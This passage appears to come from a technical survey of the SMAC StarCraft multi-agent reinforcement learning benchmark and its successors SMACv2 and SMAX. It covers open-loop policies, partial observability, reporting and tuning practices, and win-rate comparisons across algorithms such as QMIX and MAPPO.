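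Ellis and colleagues trained both closed-loop and open-loop agents with MAPPO and QMIX, using three training runs per scenario. The closed-loop agents received SMAC's usual observations plus the time step, while the open-loop agents received only the time step and their own ID number. In the open-loop versions, the parts of the algorithm used only during training, such as MAPPO's critic, still received the full state. They ran open-loop QMIX only on the scenarios that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

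| Result of open-loop training | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| MAPPO does as well as its closed-loop version | bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 2s3z |
| At least one open-loop policy performs well | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2, 27m_vs_30m, 8m_vs_9m |
| No open-loop policy learns to play well | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

Closed-loop policies did better overall, and much better on 27m_vs_30m and 8m_vs_9m (eight Marines against nine). But agents with no information about any unit's health or position still won often on both maps.

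SMAC's fixed starting positions and the enemy's single attack-move order make this possible. If the agents repeat their moves, the enemy's automatic responses repeat too, so the agents give their twelfth order in much the same situation each time. Some randomness remains unless someone fixes the game's random seed, but on many maps the variation is evidently too small to make a memorised attack fail.

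The engine and the action mask also help the agent. The engine moves a Zealot up to its target, so the agent doesn't need to know where the target is. All four maps in the table's first row have close-range units like the Zealot.

The action mask matters more because the open-loop agents kept it. Suppose a policy for 3m always ranks attacking enemy 1 first, then attacking enemy 2, attacking enemy 3 and walking east. The mask rules out attacks on enemies that are dead or out of range, so each marine walks east until it can shoot something, then shoots the lowest-numbered enemy it can reach. The marines focus their fire in a fixed order even though the policy's ranking never changes. While building a harder variant, Ellis and colleagues noticed that the mask encourages policies to weight attacks heavily, and they removed it from that variant.

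The open-loop agents acted on the timestep and a list of legal actions, which contains some information about the battle. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that SMAC is nearly deterministic than it first appears. It is still strong evidence that agents can win many SMAC battles without most of the observations the benchmark provides.

The result also doesn't show that ordinary trained teams ignore their observations. A closed-loop team on 3s5z may well react to wounded enemies, but its win rate can't show this, because a team that reacts to almost nothing scores the same. The agents still have to discover a winning sequence together during training, so even these maps test exploration and credit assignment.

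An open-loop policy's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the algorithm may have missed a sequence of actions that would often win. This happened on 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop MAPPO learned nothing but open-loop QMIX did well. It could also have happened on the four maps in the last row. The agents face a larger army on all four, which probably leaves less room for badly timed orders, but the enemy army is also larger on 27m_vs_30m and MMM2.

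Open-loop QMIX did well on 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m, where the hand-written focus-fire baseline of 2019 won no battles. A schedule of actions can therefore provide much of what these maps require beyond naive focus fire, even though the baseline's failure seemed to show that they needed sophisticated play.

### Predicting the value with the features hidden

In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues looked at what a closed-loop team had learned. QMIX estimates a joint value, which is the total future reward expected from the team's actions. If that value depended heavily on the details of the fight, nobody could predict it without knowing those details.

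For each scenario, researchers recorded 8,192 battles for training and 4,096 for evaluation from each of three trained QMIX teams. They then trained a new network of the same design to predict the original team's joint values from those battles, with some or all of the features set to zero. With all features set to zero, the network could rely only on how far the battle had progressed. Its typical error was still only 5 to 10% of the mean value for most of an episode, and it peaked at about 15%.

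The table gives errors over whole episodes, as a percentage of the mean joint value, next to the results of the open-loop test.

| Scenario | Everything hidden | Nothing hidden | Increase (points) | Did an open-loop policy do well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | yes |
| 8m_vs_9m | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | yes |
| corridor | 7.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 | no |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7 | 4.1 | 4.6 | no |
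| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 | yes, with QMIX |
| 6h_vs_8z | 12 | 5.2 | 7 | no |
| 5m_vs_6m | 21 | 14 | 7.3 | no |

*Rounding accounts for small differences in the increases.*

In both experiments, the same maps depend most on observations, except for 2c_vs_64zg. This agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone because the methods have different weaknesses.

Hiding all the features doubles the error on corridor and quadruples it on 2c_vs_64zg, so the features clearly carry information. Ellis and colleagues consider the increase small, which is fair in percentage points. On 2c_vs_64zg, nearly all of the information concerns the enemy. Hiding the enemies' health alone adds 3.7 points to the error, while hiding everything about the teammate adds 0.2, which is strikingly little for a benchmark of teamwork.

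A network can also predict the value well without being accurate enough to choose good actions. On 27m_vs_30m, killing one enemy Marine earns about 0.59 points of reward in total, and a single hit earns 0.065. With everything hidden, the prediction error is 0.49, which equals the reward for between seven and eight hits. That is accurate enough to estimate roughly how the battle is going, but not to choose which of two enemies to shoot. Even with nothing hidden the error is 0.34, so the test is too coarse to settle how much observations matter to individual decisions. It does show that trained teams' battles follow much the same course each time.

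### What counts as hidden information

Agents in SMAC cannot see the whole battlefield, and Samvelyan and colleagues presented this as one of the benchmark's main challenges. Ellis and colleagues argue that the limit rarely matters. They call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something that is relevant to a second agent's present or future choice, and that the second agent neither knows nor can infer from its own observation.

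The conditions exclude hidden information that makes no difference to play. They also exclude facts an agent can infer, because it can then solve the problem alone, and facts no agent can discover, because cooperation can't supply them. For instance, no agent observes a marine's weapon cooldown, so hiding it tests memory rather than teamwork.

In 3m, a marine sees in every direction and further than it can shoot, so it normally spots an enemy approaching from behind before it could act on a teammate's warning. The armies also start in tight groups and the enemy comes to the agents, so no agent has to scout. Once the fight begins, most agents observe most of what matters, and each can move into range and attack what it sees.

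The definition matters because much of a Dec-POMDP's difficulty comes from agents having different information. Solving Dec-POMDPs in general is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. If all the agents effectively know the same things, each can work out what a central controller would order and carry out its own part. In the extreme case of a deterministic battle, agents can infer everything they need from the timestep alone, so their observations don't matter.

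The similar results of IPPO and MAPPO fit this account. MAPPO's critic uses the full state during training, yet Yu and colleagues found that the two methods performed nearly equally on most maps. The clearest exception is 27m_vs_30m, where the better version of MAPPO had a win rate of 93.8% and IPPO had 69.5%. That map has the largest team of agents, and its 27 marines probably spread well beyond one another's sight. This evidence is indirect because MAPPO's critic affects only training, and neither method gives agents extra information in battle.

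### Six maps out of fourteen

Researchers mainly used SMAC to compare how well algorithms learn. Its scores might still support that comparison even if they reveal little about how a team plays. Of the 75 papers that Gorsane and colleagues examined, 37 used SMAC, but researchers had no agreed list of maps to run, and most papers reported only a few.

Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the 2019 data, which had five runs of each algorithm on 14 maps. Across all 14 maps, QMIX outperformed VDN, as Samvelyan and colleagues had reported. They then repeated the comparison on only corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m, 3s_vs_5z, 2s_vs_1sc and bane_vs_bane. They classed two of these maps as easy, two as medium and two as hard, which is a common spread in the literature, but they chose these particular six to show how much the choice of maps matters. On this subset, QMIX's advantage disappeared, and VDN even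 appeared to learn from less experience.

In the 2019 results, QMIX's win rate averaged 65% across all 14 maps and VDN's averaged 53%. Nearly the whole gap came from MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg. The subset leaves out these three maps, and on the six maps it includes, QMIX averages 58% and VDN 59%.

There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14. A researcher who runs many maps and reports the ones that "show the effect most clearly" can therefore reach almost any ranking of two similar methods, without making up results or intending to mislead. Reporting all 14 maps doesn't settle which method is better either, since QMIX's 12-point average lead over VDN comes mostly from large wins on three maps, with near-ties on the other eleven.

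Readers often could not judge such differences. Gorsane and colleagues found that 26 of the 75 papers gave no measure of spread. Papers on SMAC typically used about five training runs. Roughly 40% of the 2021 papers had no ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a new method one at a time to see which help.

### Whose QMIX?

QMIX appeared in 35 of the 75 papers, more than any other algorithm, and its reported win rates on the same map varied widely. Gorsane and colleagues looked closely at the MMM2 map and found that different environment versions and training lengths explained part of the variation. Some remained after they had matched the papers on every reported detail, so unreported details must account for the rest.

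In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) showed how much such details can matter. They kept QMIX's central idea but changed the optimiser that adjusts the network's weights, the number of steps each learning target looks ahead, the size of the network, and the store of past battles. On the 6h_vs_8z map, extending the period over which agents phase out random exploration from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate by 38 percentage points, but training collapsed when the period was extended to a million steps.

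The next table sets several versions of QMIX beside MAPPO.

| Scenario | QMIX, Samvelyan and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Hu and colleagues, general settings | QMIX, Hu and colleagues, tuned per map | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 76 | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 39 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 83 | 75 | 93 | 84 |
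| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 9 | 84 | 93 | 88 |
| corridor | 1 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Win rates in per cent.*

On 6h_vs_8z, MAPPO either beats QMIX by 79 points or loses to it by five, depending on which group's QMIX result is used. Yu and colleagues re-implemented QMIX and searched as many combinations of settings for it as for MAPPO. But the two groups searched different settings, so Yu and colleagues could have missed the ones that made QMIX stronger.

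MAPPO is just as sensitive to its training settings. Yu and colleagues found that splitting each batch of experience into four parts made it fail on every map selected for the comparison, while using the whole batch at once gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps. Reusing each batch 15 times, instead of five or ten, made performance much worse on MMM2 and corridor. Settings like these are common in single-agent work, which may be why researchers underrated MAPPO for so long.

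Implementation details also decided a more theoretical dispute about QMIX's assumption that when one agent's own value estimate rises, the team's estimate never falls. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VDN's plain sum satisfies this condition too, so QMIX is the more flexible of the two. But some tasks break the assumption, such as a small game in which two agents earn 12 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The first action is good only if the partner also chooses it, and QMIX can settle for 0. Several later algorithms relaxed the assumption and reported better results than QMIX on SMAC.

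Hu and colleagues retested these successors to QMIX after tuning every algorithm's settings to a comparable extent. QMIX averaged 94% across the nine SMAC maps in the comparison, while Qatten averaged 93%, QPLEX 92% and WQMIX 90%. VDN, the simplest algorithm, also averaged 90%.

QMIX's lead over VDN comes almost entirely from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where it won 75% of games to VDN's 43%. That map was one of the two on which Hu and colleagues chose the settings. On the other eight maps, QMIX averaged 96.8% and VDN 96.4%, so the results are weak evidence that QMIX is the better method. It is safer to conclude that earlier improvements on SMAC owed much to tuning, and that SMAC barely distinguishes these methods once they are tuned equally.

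Hu and colleagues suggest that one reason is SMAC's reward. Most of that reward is for damage, which can be divided among the agents that dealt it, so even a plain sum of the agents' individual values describes the team's value quite well. They also removed the assumption from two actor-critic methods that don't strictly need it, and both learned less efficiently. Algorithms that can represent more complicated dependence between teammates gain little on a benchmark with this reward, even if other tasks need that ability.

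### Faults of the environment and faults of its users

Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol with ten training runs, confidence intervals, full disclosure of settings, and a final test of 320 battles using the best policy from training. At a 50% win rate, increasing the test from 32 battles to 320 cuts the standard error from nine percentage points to under three. They also want each environment's designers to name a compulsory set of maps.

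These rules address how researchers used SMAC: picking maps, tuning their own method harder than its rivals, running too few training runs and leaving out details. They would not have exposed the problem Ellis and colleagues found. A team that had memorised its attack on 3s5z would score close to 100% in all ten runs, and the extra test battles would only make the figure more precise. The fixed starts, the enemy's single order, the wide sight ranges and the easily divided reward are part of the environment, so they were present even when researchers followed every rule.

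Both researchers' tuning practices and SMAC's design contributed to overfitting. Researchers normally tuned and tested an algorithm on the same battle, as Hu and colleagues did when they tuned QMIX separately for each map. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the older safeguard of tuning an algorithm on one sample of environments and testing it on another from the same family. But a SMAC scenario never varies, so it offers no second sample. SMACv2 provides one by drawing new armies and positions for every battle.

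## SMACv2: random armies, real ranges and hidden enemies

In SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues varied the armies and starting positions and also gave each type of unit its own sight and attack range. In SMAC, every unit had a sight range of 9 and an attack range of 6. The battles still take place in StarCraft II, against a simple scripted enemy.

The benchmark has 15 scenarios, five for each of the game's three races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg), because StarCraft II does not allow units of different races on one team. For each race, three scenarios are symmetric, with 5, 10 or 20 units on each side. In the other two, 10 agents face 11 enemies or 20 agents face 23.

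### From the draw to the first shot

Each race has three unit types, all of which appeared in SMAC. Two are common, and the third is rare.

| Race | Probability 45% | Probability 45% | Probability 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Stalker | Zealot | Colossus |
| Terran | Marine | Marauder | Medivac |
| Zerg | Zergling | Hydralisk | Baneling |

The rare units would distort the battles if they came up often. A fight with many Colossi depends mainly on which side uses them better, and Medivacs can't attack. When there were many Banelings, Ellis and colleagues saw agents spread out and hide in the corners, a tactic that would win if the enemy's Banelings blew themselves up.

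In a protoss_5_vs_5 battle, the generator might fill the team's five slots with a Stalker, a Zealot, a Stalker, a Colossus and a Zealot, in that order. With independent draws, that sequence has a probability of 0.45⁴ × 0.1 = 0.0041, or about one battle in 244. The same five units come up in any order in about 12% of battles, and 59% of battles have no Colossus. The enemy gets the same units as the team, plus one or three extra units in the asymmetric scenarios, drawn with the same probabilities.

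SMACv2 uses two kinds of starting positions. In a "reflect" battle, the agents appear at random points on one side of the map, and the enemy's positions are their mirror image. On a map 32 units wide, an agent 6 units from the left edge would have an enemy opposite it, 6 units from the right edge. In a "surround" battle, the agents start in the centre with enemies along all four diagonals.

SMACv2 takes its ranges from StarCraft II but sets a minimum attack range of 2, because Ellis and colleagues found that true ranges made attacking too difficult for close-range units. An agent therefore has to steer its Zealot to within 2 map units of the target. In SMAC, the agent could order the attack from 6 units away, and the game engine would move the Zealot the rest of the way.

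Each agent also observes two things that SMAC left out: its own position on the map and the direction of its field of view. The reward formula is the same apart from a correction, which stops agents from earning reward when enemies heal. (*HiComm* (2026), a paper on communication between agents, describes the reward as unchanged.)

Suppose the team has memorised orders that win this battle, and that agent 4, the Colossus, walks east for six steps and then attacks enemy 2. In the next battle, agent 4 may be a Zealot that starts in a different corner, with enemy 2 far from its path. If the enemies surround the team in that battle, walking east takes agent 4 away from its teammates and towards one group of enemies while others close in behind it. An agent's number identified a particular unit in a particular place in SMAC, but in SMACv2 it is almost useless for predicting the agent's unit type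 or starting position.

The training and test battles come from the same distribution, so a trained team never meets a new type of unit at test time. Three unit types can fill five slots in only 3⁵ = 243 ways, and 10 million training steps cover tens of thousands of battles, so a five-unit team meets all the common armies many times during training. At test time, it has to generalise mainly to new positions and new combinations of army and position.

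### Ten million steps of training

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX, a successor to QMIX, for 10 million steps with three runs per scenario. They also trained an open-loop version of MAPPO. Because the starts are random, it failed to learn a good policy on any map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often.

The ordinary algorithms won about half their battles on the symmetric maps. Their win rates were very low on the asymmetric maps, and lowest when 20 agents faced 23 enemies. All the algorithms had the most trouble with the Zerg maps. QMIX needed less experience than MAPPO to learn and clearly beat it on two Protoss maps, but MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger maps when training stopped. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so a critic with access to the full state seemed to add little.

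Ellis and colleagues also found that symmetric maps got no harder as the teams grew from 5 to 20 units. Later results suggest that this depends on the algorithm. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AgentMixer*, compared MAPPO with their new method of the same name. Zhao and Xie compared MAPPO with their own new method, MACA. Both groups trained teams for 10 million steps on the maps with 5 and 10 units.

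| Scenario | MAPPO, Li and colleagues | MAPPO, Zhao and Xie | IPPO, Zhao and Xie | AgentMixer | MACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| protoss_5_vs_5 | 51 | 57 | 54 | 68 | 79 |
| terran_5_vs_5 | 48 | 51 | 58 | 71 | 74 |
| zerg_5_vs_5 | 48 | 42 | 38 | 66 | 63 |
| protoss_10_vs_10 | 40 | 53 | 38 | 47 | 76 |
| terran_10_vs_10 | 29 | 40 | 35 | 50 | 75 |
| zerg_10_vs_10 | 38 | 40 | 22 | 52 | 63 |

*Win rates in per cent: medians for Li and colleagues, means for Zhao and Xie.*

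MACA does about as well with ten units as with five, while IPPO loses between 16 and 23 points. MAPPO's lead over IPPO also grows on the larger maps, to 15 points for Protoss and 18 for Zerg. With ten units on each side, central information during training seems to help.

Different groups' results for the same algorithm agree better on SMACv2 than on SMAC's hardest maps. *MAGIC* (2026) reports a 47.5% win rate for MAPPO on the five-unit Protoss map, which puts three groups' figures within nine points of one another. The groups agree less about which algorithm is better. Ellis and colleagues found QMIX generally ahead of MAPPO, but in *MAGIC* QMIX trails MAPPO by 11 points on this map. *MAGIC*'s own method wins 66.5% of games on the same map and 97.8% on the original SMAC map 3s5z, so SMACv2 still has room to distinguish strong methods.

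### Which change made the battles harder

Ellis and colleagues repeated their masking test on the five-unit maps. The table gives the errors in predicting QMIX's joint value, as percentages of its mean.

| | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with everything hidden | 17.9 | 24.3 | 33 |
| Error with nothing hidden | 6.0 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Increase from hiding everything (points) | 11.9 | 14.8 | 17.6 |
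| Increase from hiding all enemy information | 5.5 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Increase from hiding all teammate information | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Increase from hiding enemy health alone | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Hiding everything adds at least about 12 points on every map, compared with at most 7 on the original SMAC maps tested. Information about teammates also matters, far more than it did on SMAC's 2c_vs_64zg.

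Part of the increase would appear even if the agents ignored their observations. When the armies and starts vary, some battles are easier to win than others from the first step, and a network given only the time can't distinguish them. Although the test shows that battles differ a great deal, it doesn't measure how much an agent needs its observations to choose an action. The failure of the open-loop policy is better evidence of that need.

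To find out which changes caused the difficulty, Ellis and colleagues undid them one at a time and retrained MAPPO on the five-unit maps.

- **Starting positions.** Without random starts, MAPPO won close to 100% of its battles. Reflect and surround starts were about equally hard, and mixing them added no further difficulty.
- **Unit types.** Armies made up of a single type were easier, and the gap between the easiest army and the normal mixture was large for all three races. Zealots or Zerglings alone were easier than armies with ranged units, perhaps because the enemy chases units and close-range fighters can exploit this better.
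- **Ranges.** SMAC's uniform ranges made the battles only slightly easier.
- **Memory.** Networks without memory did significantly worse but still learned reasonable policies. The relative loss was largest for Zerg, possibly because Baneling explosions force agents to spread out, which leaves each of them seeing less.

The near-perfect win rate with fixed starts in the first result means that random armies alone were not much of an obstacle. They seem to become one when combined with random starts. But removing the random starts may also have changed the tactical problem, because SMAC's armies start in tight groups, while a reflect battle scatters the agents over half the map and a surround battle puts enemies on every side. Some of the difficulty may come from starting scattered or surrounded rather than from not knowing where the battle will start. A test that repeated one scattered formation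 in every battle would separate the two effects.

### Enemies that only one agent can see

Random starts make observations useful, but they don't guarantee that agents need information from one another. Ellis and colleagues added three more maps to create that need, one per race, and called them the extended partial observability challenge (EPO).

The first agent to see an enemy keeps seeing it normally, with ties broken at random. The environment then makes one random draw for each of the other agents. With probability p, the agent can see that enemy whenever it comes within sight range. Otherwise, the agent can't see it at any distance. These results last for the rest of the battle unless the first observer dies. In that case, the next agent to come within sight range of the enemy takes over the first observer's role, and the environment draws again for the others.

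Six agents fight five enemies. Once an enemy is within range of all six agents, an average of 1 + 5p of them can see it. That is all six when p = 1, 3.5 when p = 0.5, and one when p = 0, the recommended setting. With p = 0, at least one agent can't see any enemy, because only one agent can see each of the five enemies. The agents can't send each other messages, so they would have to signal through their movements and attacks.

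EPO also drops the action mask, so an agent may order an attack on any enemy at any time, but an illegal order does nothing and wastes the step. When Ellis and colleagues left the mask in place, p = 0 and p = 1 gave almost the same win rates. An agent could still tell from its list of legal actions which enemies it could attack, so it could favour attacking without risking a wasted step. The extra agent is also there to make the gap between the two settings clearer. With five against five, the gap was smaller, probably because the teams were still struggling with more basic skills than choosing targets together.

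Without the mask and with six agents on the team, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps at p = 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0. Results at p = 0.5 were close to those at p = 0, although more than three times as many agents could see each enemy. The need to focus fire helps explain this, because agents must see the same enemy to attack it together. At p = 0.5, once one agent has spotted an enemy, the chance that two given teammates can both see it is only one in four, and the chance that all six agents can see it is one in 32. QMIX had the smaller gap between p = 0 and p = 1, which may mean that it makes better use of the global state during training.

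How much of the gap is due to missing information depends on whether agents can attack enemies they don't see. In discussing the mask, Ellis and colleagues describe p = 0 as the case where "only the first ally to see an enemy can target it". If that also holds without the mask, two agents can never shoot the same enemy while its observer is alive, so focus fire is impossible however well the team communicates, and part of the gap comes from lost firepower. If agents can attack enemies they don't see, a team could in principle close much of the gap by learning to follow its observers. A control team whose members shared all their observations but kept the same targeting limits would separate the effect of missing information from that of lost firepower.

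### Would agents do better if they saw everything?

The 15 standard maps don't use the EPO rules, yet *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) describes SMACv2 itself as enforcing "meaningful partial observability". *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) objects that Ellis and colleagues never provided a way to measure it.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) proposes the criterion that agents with more information about the state should perform better than agents with less. If they don't, a method for coping with hidden information can improve results little. On SMACv2, Li and colleagues compared ordinary MAPPO teams, whose members had only their own observations, with a version of MAPPO that received the full state during test battles as well as training. The two performed about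 equally well, and Li and colleagues concluded that global information is not important for learning in SMACv2.

Their main results support the same conclusion. MAT-Dec, one of their comparison methods, uses full information even in test battles, but its win rates average 45% over the six maps in the earlier table. MAPPO averages 42%, and AgentMixer, whose agents act on their own observations, averages 59%. These are different algorithms, so the averages are weaker evidence than the direct test with MAPPO.

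This is compatible with the finding that networks without memory do worse, because the standard maps can reward memory while offering little reason to share information. Memory helps an agent recall facts from its own past, such as where an enemy stood before it moved out of sight, without a teammate having to supply them.

There is another possible reason why the full state didn't help: the algorithm may have failed to use it. Liao, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that seeing further often made QMIX worse. They trained teams on the original SMAC maps with sight ranges of 9, 15 and 21, using five training runs per setting. They also tested a controller that chose one sight range for the whole team before each training battle, picking the range d with the highest score:

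score(d) = average recent return with d + 2 × √(log min(e, 5,000) / N(d)).

Here e is the number of battles so far, and N(d) is how many of the last 5,000 battles used range d. The square root is larger for ranges that have rarely been tried, so the controller keeps testing them. After training, the team uses the range with the best recent average.

| Scenario | Fixed at 9 | Fixed at 15 | Fixed at 21 | Chosen, up to 9 | Chosen, up to 15 | Chosen, up to 21 |
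|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 10 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 45 | 23 | 12 | 51 | 50 | 47 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 40 | 12 | 19 | 54 | 55 | 68 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 72 | 50 | 29 | 68 | 66 | 71 |
| 3s5z | 85 | 81 | 78 | 85 | 77 | 74 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 57 | 19 | 74 | 65 | 71 |

*Win rates in per cent.*

On MMM2, extending the sight range from 9 to 21 cut the win rate from 69% to 19%, even though the agents only gained information. Letting the controller choose raised the win rate to 71%. At SMAC's usual limit of 9, the controller added only about four percentage points on average, and it lowered the win rate on 3s_vs_5z.

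Liao and colleagues also replaced the global state that QMIX normally receives in training with all the agents' observations joined together, so a longer sight range changed the central network's input too. That may explain part of the drop. Even so, the result weakens the inference that Li and colleagues drew. Equal win rates with and without the full state show that MAPPO gained nothing from the extra information in their tests, but a better learner might still gain something from it.

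*GlobeDiff* (2026) proposes a method for reconstructing the global state from local observations. It reports that agents' observations in the original SMAC already contain enough information, so its tests on both SMAC and SMACv2 remove enemy types and hit points from every agent's observations. Because no agent can see an enemy's health, an agent can tell teammates about it only indirectly, from how often it has hit that enemy. The change therefore tests inference more than cooperation. EPO instead hides each enemy from some agents and shows it to others, which is closer to the definition.

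### Observations that are sometimes wrong

SMACv2 can hide information from an agent, but what the agent does observe is correct. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduced MessySMAC, which makes observations unreliable on the original SMAC maps. With probability φ, the environment reverses the sign of the measured values in an agent's observation, so an enemy to the east appears to be to the west. The units also take K random steps before the battle officially begins, during which the enemy can attack them. The standard settings are φ = 15% and K = 10.

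At 15%, an agent has an 80% chance of receiving at least one false observation in ten steps. This noise may be easier to undo than that figure suggests. If the environment flips the sign of every value in an observation together, the agent's own health becomes negative, which is impossible in SMAC, so a network could learn to recognise the change and reverse it. If values flip separately, an agent can't always recover an enemy's true direction from one observation and sometimes has to compare it with earlier ones.

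Phan and colleagues argue that noise exposes a weakness in training with the full state, and illustrate this with a small problem called Dec-Tiger. Two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. An agent that listens loses 1 point and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. When both agents open the same door, they earn 20 points if it is safe and lose 50 if it hides the tiger.

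If one agent hears the tiger on the left and the other hears it on the right, their combined observations leave the odds at 50:50. Opening a door together then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −15, while listening again has a reward of only −2. But a central critic that receives the tiger's position as input assigns +20 to opening the safe door. Training with that critic can make the agents confident about which door is safe, even though they can't determine this from their observations.

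Phan and colleagues propose AERIAL, which keeps QMIX's structure but replaces the full state in training with the contents of all the agents' memories. They compared it with five other algorithms on six MessySMAC maps, with 2 million training steps and 20 runs, and AERIAL did best on all six. MAPPO made notable progress only on 2c_vs_64zg, although with the same amount of training it had won 61 to 90% of its battles on five of the six original maps. Every method tested at several settings did worse as φ or K increased.

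MAPPO's poor results fit the argument about the full state, but 2 million steps is a short run for it, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also changes the observations and the starting conditions together. But Phan and colleagues varied φ and K separately for AERIAL and the strongest QMIX-type methods, and AERIAL kept the highest average win rate throughout.

### One win rate for many armies

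A SMACv2 win rate is an average over all the battles the generator can produce:

W = Σ P(d) × w(d), summed over all draws d,

where P(d) is the probability of a particular combination of armies and positions, and w(d) is the team's chance of winning from there. Papers normally report only W, which can hide large differences. A team that wins every five-unit Protoss battle without a Colossus and loses every battle with one scores 59%. So does a team that wins 59% of both kinds.

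*AIR* (2024), a paper on exploration, goes further and says that the two line-ups can be so unequal that no algorithm can reach 100%. This can't be the explanation on the symmetric maps, where both sides get the same units. MAPPO's near-perfect win rate with fixed starts also suggests that almost all five-unit armies can win from a reasonable position. A few line-ups may still be unwinnable. If each side got five Medivacs, neither could hurt the other, so time would run out and the agents would lose. This would happen once in 100,000 battles, if the generator allowed it at all. Near-unwinnable battles are more likely to come from the starting position, for instance when a surround start leaves slow or fragile units closest to the enemy.

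The objection is stronger on the asymmetric maps. When 20 Protoss agents face 23 enemies, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three extra enemies is a Colossus; otherwise, all three are Stalkers or Zealots. Nobody knows the highest achievable win rate on these maps, so a score of 10% might mean that a team plays badly or that it wins most of the winnable battles. Comparing two algorithms on the same map is still fair if each plays enough battles.

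Ellis and colleagues used only 20 test battles at a time, so a single measured win rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Zhao and Xie used 40, which lowers the standard error to eight points. Testing two algorithms on the same list of armies and starting positions would make their scores easier to compare, since neither could get easier battles by chance.

Researchers also change the generator. *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation* (2023) kept SMACv2's random starts and true ranges but used only Stalkers, because random armies make it hard for agents to settle on a stable way of communicating. Its smallest map has 5 Stalkers against 6. Win rates on that map and on protoss_5_vs_5 both count as SMACv2 results, but only the protoss_5_vs_5 team has to work out which units it has.

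## SMAX: a new engine with custom units and two playable sides

SMACv2 changed the armies, starting positions and ranges, but its battles still ran in StarCraft II, which limits what benchmark designers can build. Teams can't mix races, and designers have to write any new enemy rule in the game's map editor, which Rutherford and colleagues point out has no simple interface for writing code. Having a second learning team control the enemy units takes a lot of engineering work.

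The game is also a large download, at about 3.7 gigabytes according to Michalski and colleagues, and all of it has to run throughout training although SMAC uses only a small part. It runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), so a typical university lab can simulate only a limited number of battles at once.

### Two replacements for StarCraft II

Michalski and colleagues built SMAClite to run without StarCraft II. It is written in Python and reads its units and scenarios from plain text files, so a researcher can add another enemy Marine or give Zerglings more health without opening the map editor.

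Movement was harder to copy because StarCraft II's code is closed. Units in the game step aside for one another, and players use this to block or surround enemies. In SMAClite, each unit works out which velocities would lead to a collision within a set time. If two units are on course to collide, each makes half of the necessary correction. Each unit then takes the safe velocity closest to the one it would otherwise take. SMAClite is faster than SMAC and needs less memory, but it can't run on a graphics processor (GPU), which could simulate thousands of battles at once.

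SMAX is part of JaxMARL, a library of environments and algorithms that Rutherford and colleagues wrote in JAX, a tool for running Python code on GPUs. Each unit is a disc on a flat plane. The engine moves all the discs, then pushes apart any that overlap, which is simpler than SMAClite's method. Agents choose from the same moves and attacks as in SMAC, and each decision again covers eight ticks of the simulation.

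Sight and attack ranges in SMAX follow StarCraft II, as they do in SMACv2. But SMAX agents also observe weapon cooldowns, which SMAC left out, so a kiting Stalker relies less on memory to know when it can fire again.

Researchers can define their own unit types and mix races freely. Three of the scenarios imitate SMACv2. They have 5, 10 or 20 units a side, and the engine draws each unit with equal probability from all available types. SMAX does not have the three rare units of SMACv2, which leaves six types. These can fill five slots in 6⁵ = 7,776 ways, compared with 243 for one race in SMACv2.

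JAX requires the number of agents to stay fixed during a battle, so dead units keep submitting dummy actions until the end. A designer who wanted reinforcements to arrive halfway through would have to include them from the start.

### Draws and an even reward split

Suppose two Marines fire at each other at the same moment, and one more hit would kill either of them. StarCraft II carries out actions in random order, so one Marine dies before its shot counts. In SMAX, some actions are simultaneous, so both Marines can die. If they were the last units on each side, the battle is a draw and both teams get a reward of 0.

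SMAX always assigns half of the maximum return to damage and half to winning, whatever the size of the armies. A return therefore places limits on the win rate. Let ρ be a team's average return as a share of the maximum, and W its win rate. Each win earns the full amount, and any other battle earns between nothing and half, so

2ρ − 1 ≤ W ≤ ρ.

In SMAX, a team with 75% of the maximum return wins between 50% and 75% of its battles, while a team with the same share in SMAC's 27m_vs_30m might never have won. These bounds on the win rate also hold more reliably in SMAX because its units neither heal nor regenerate, so a team can't collect extra reward by letting an enemy recover.

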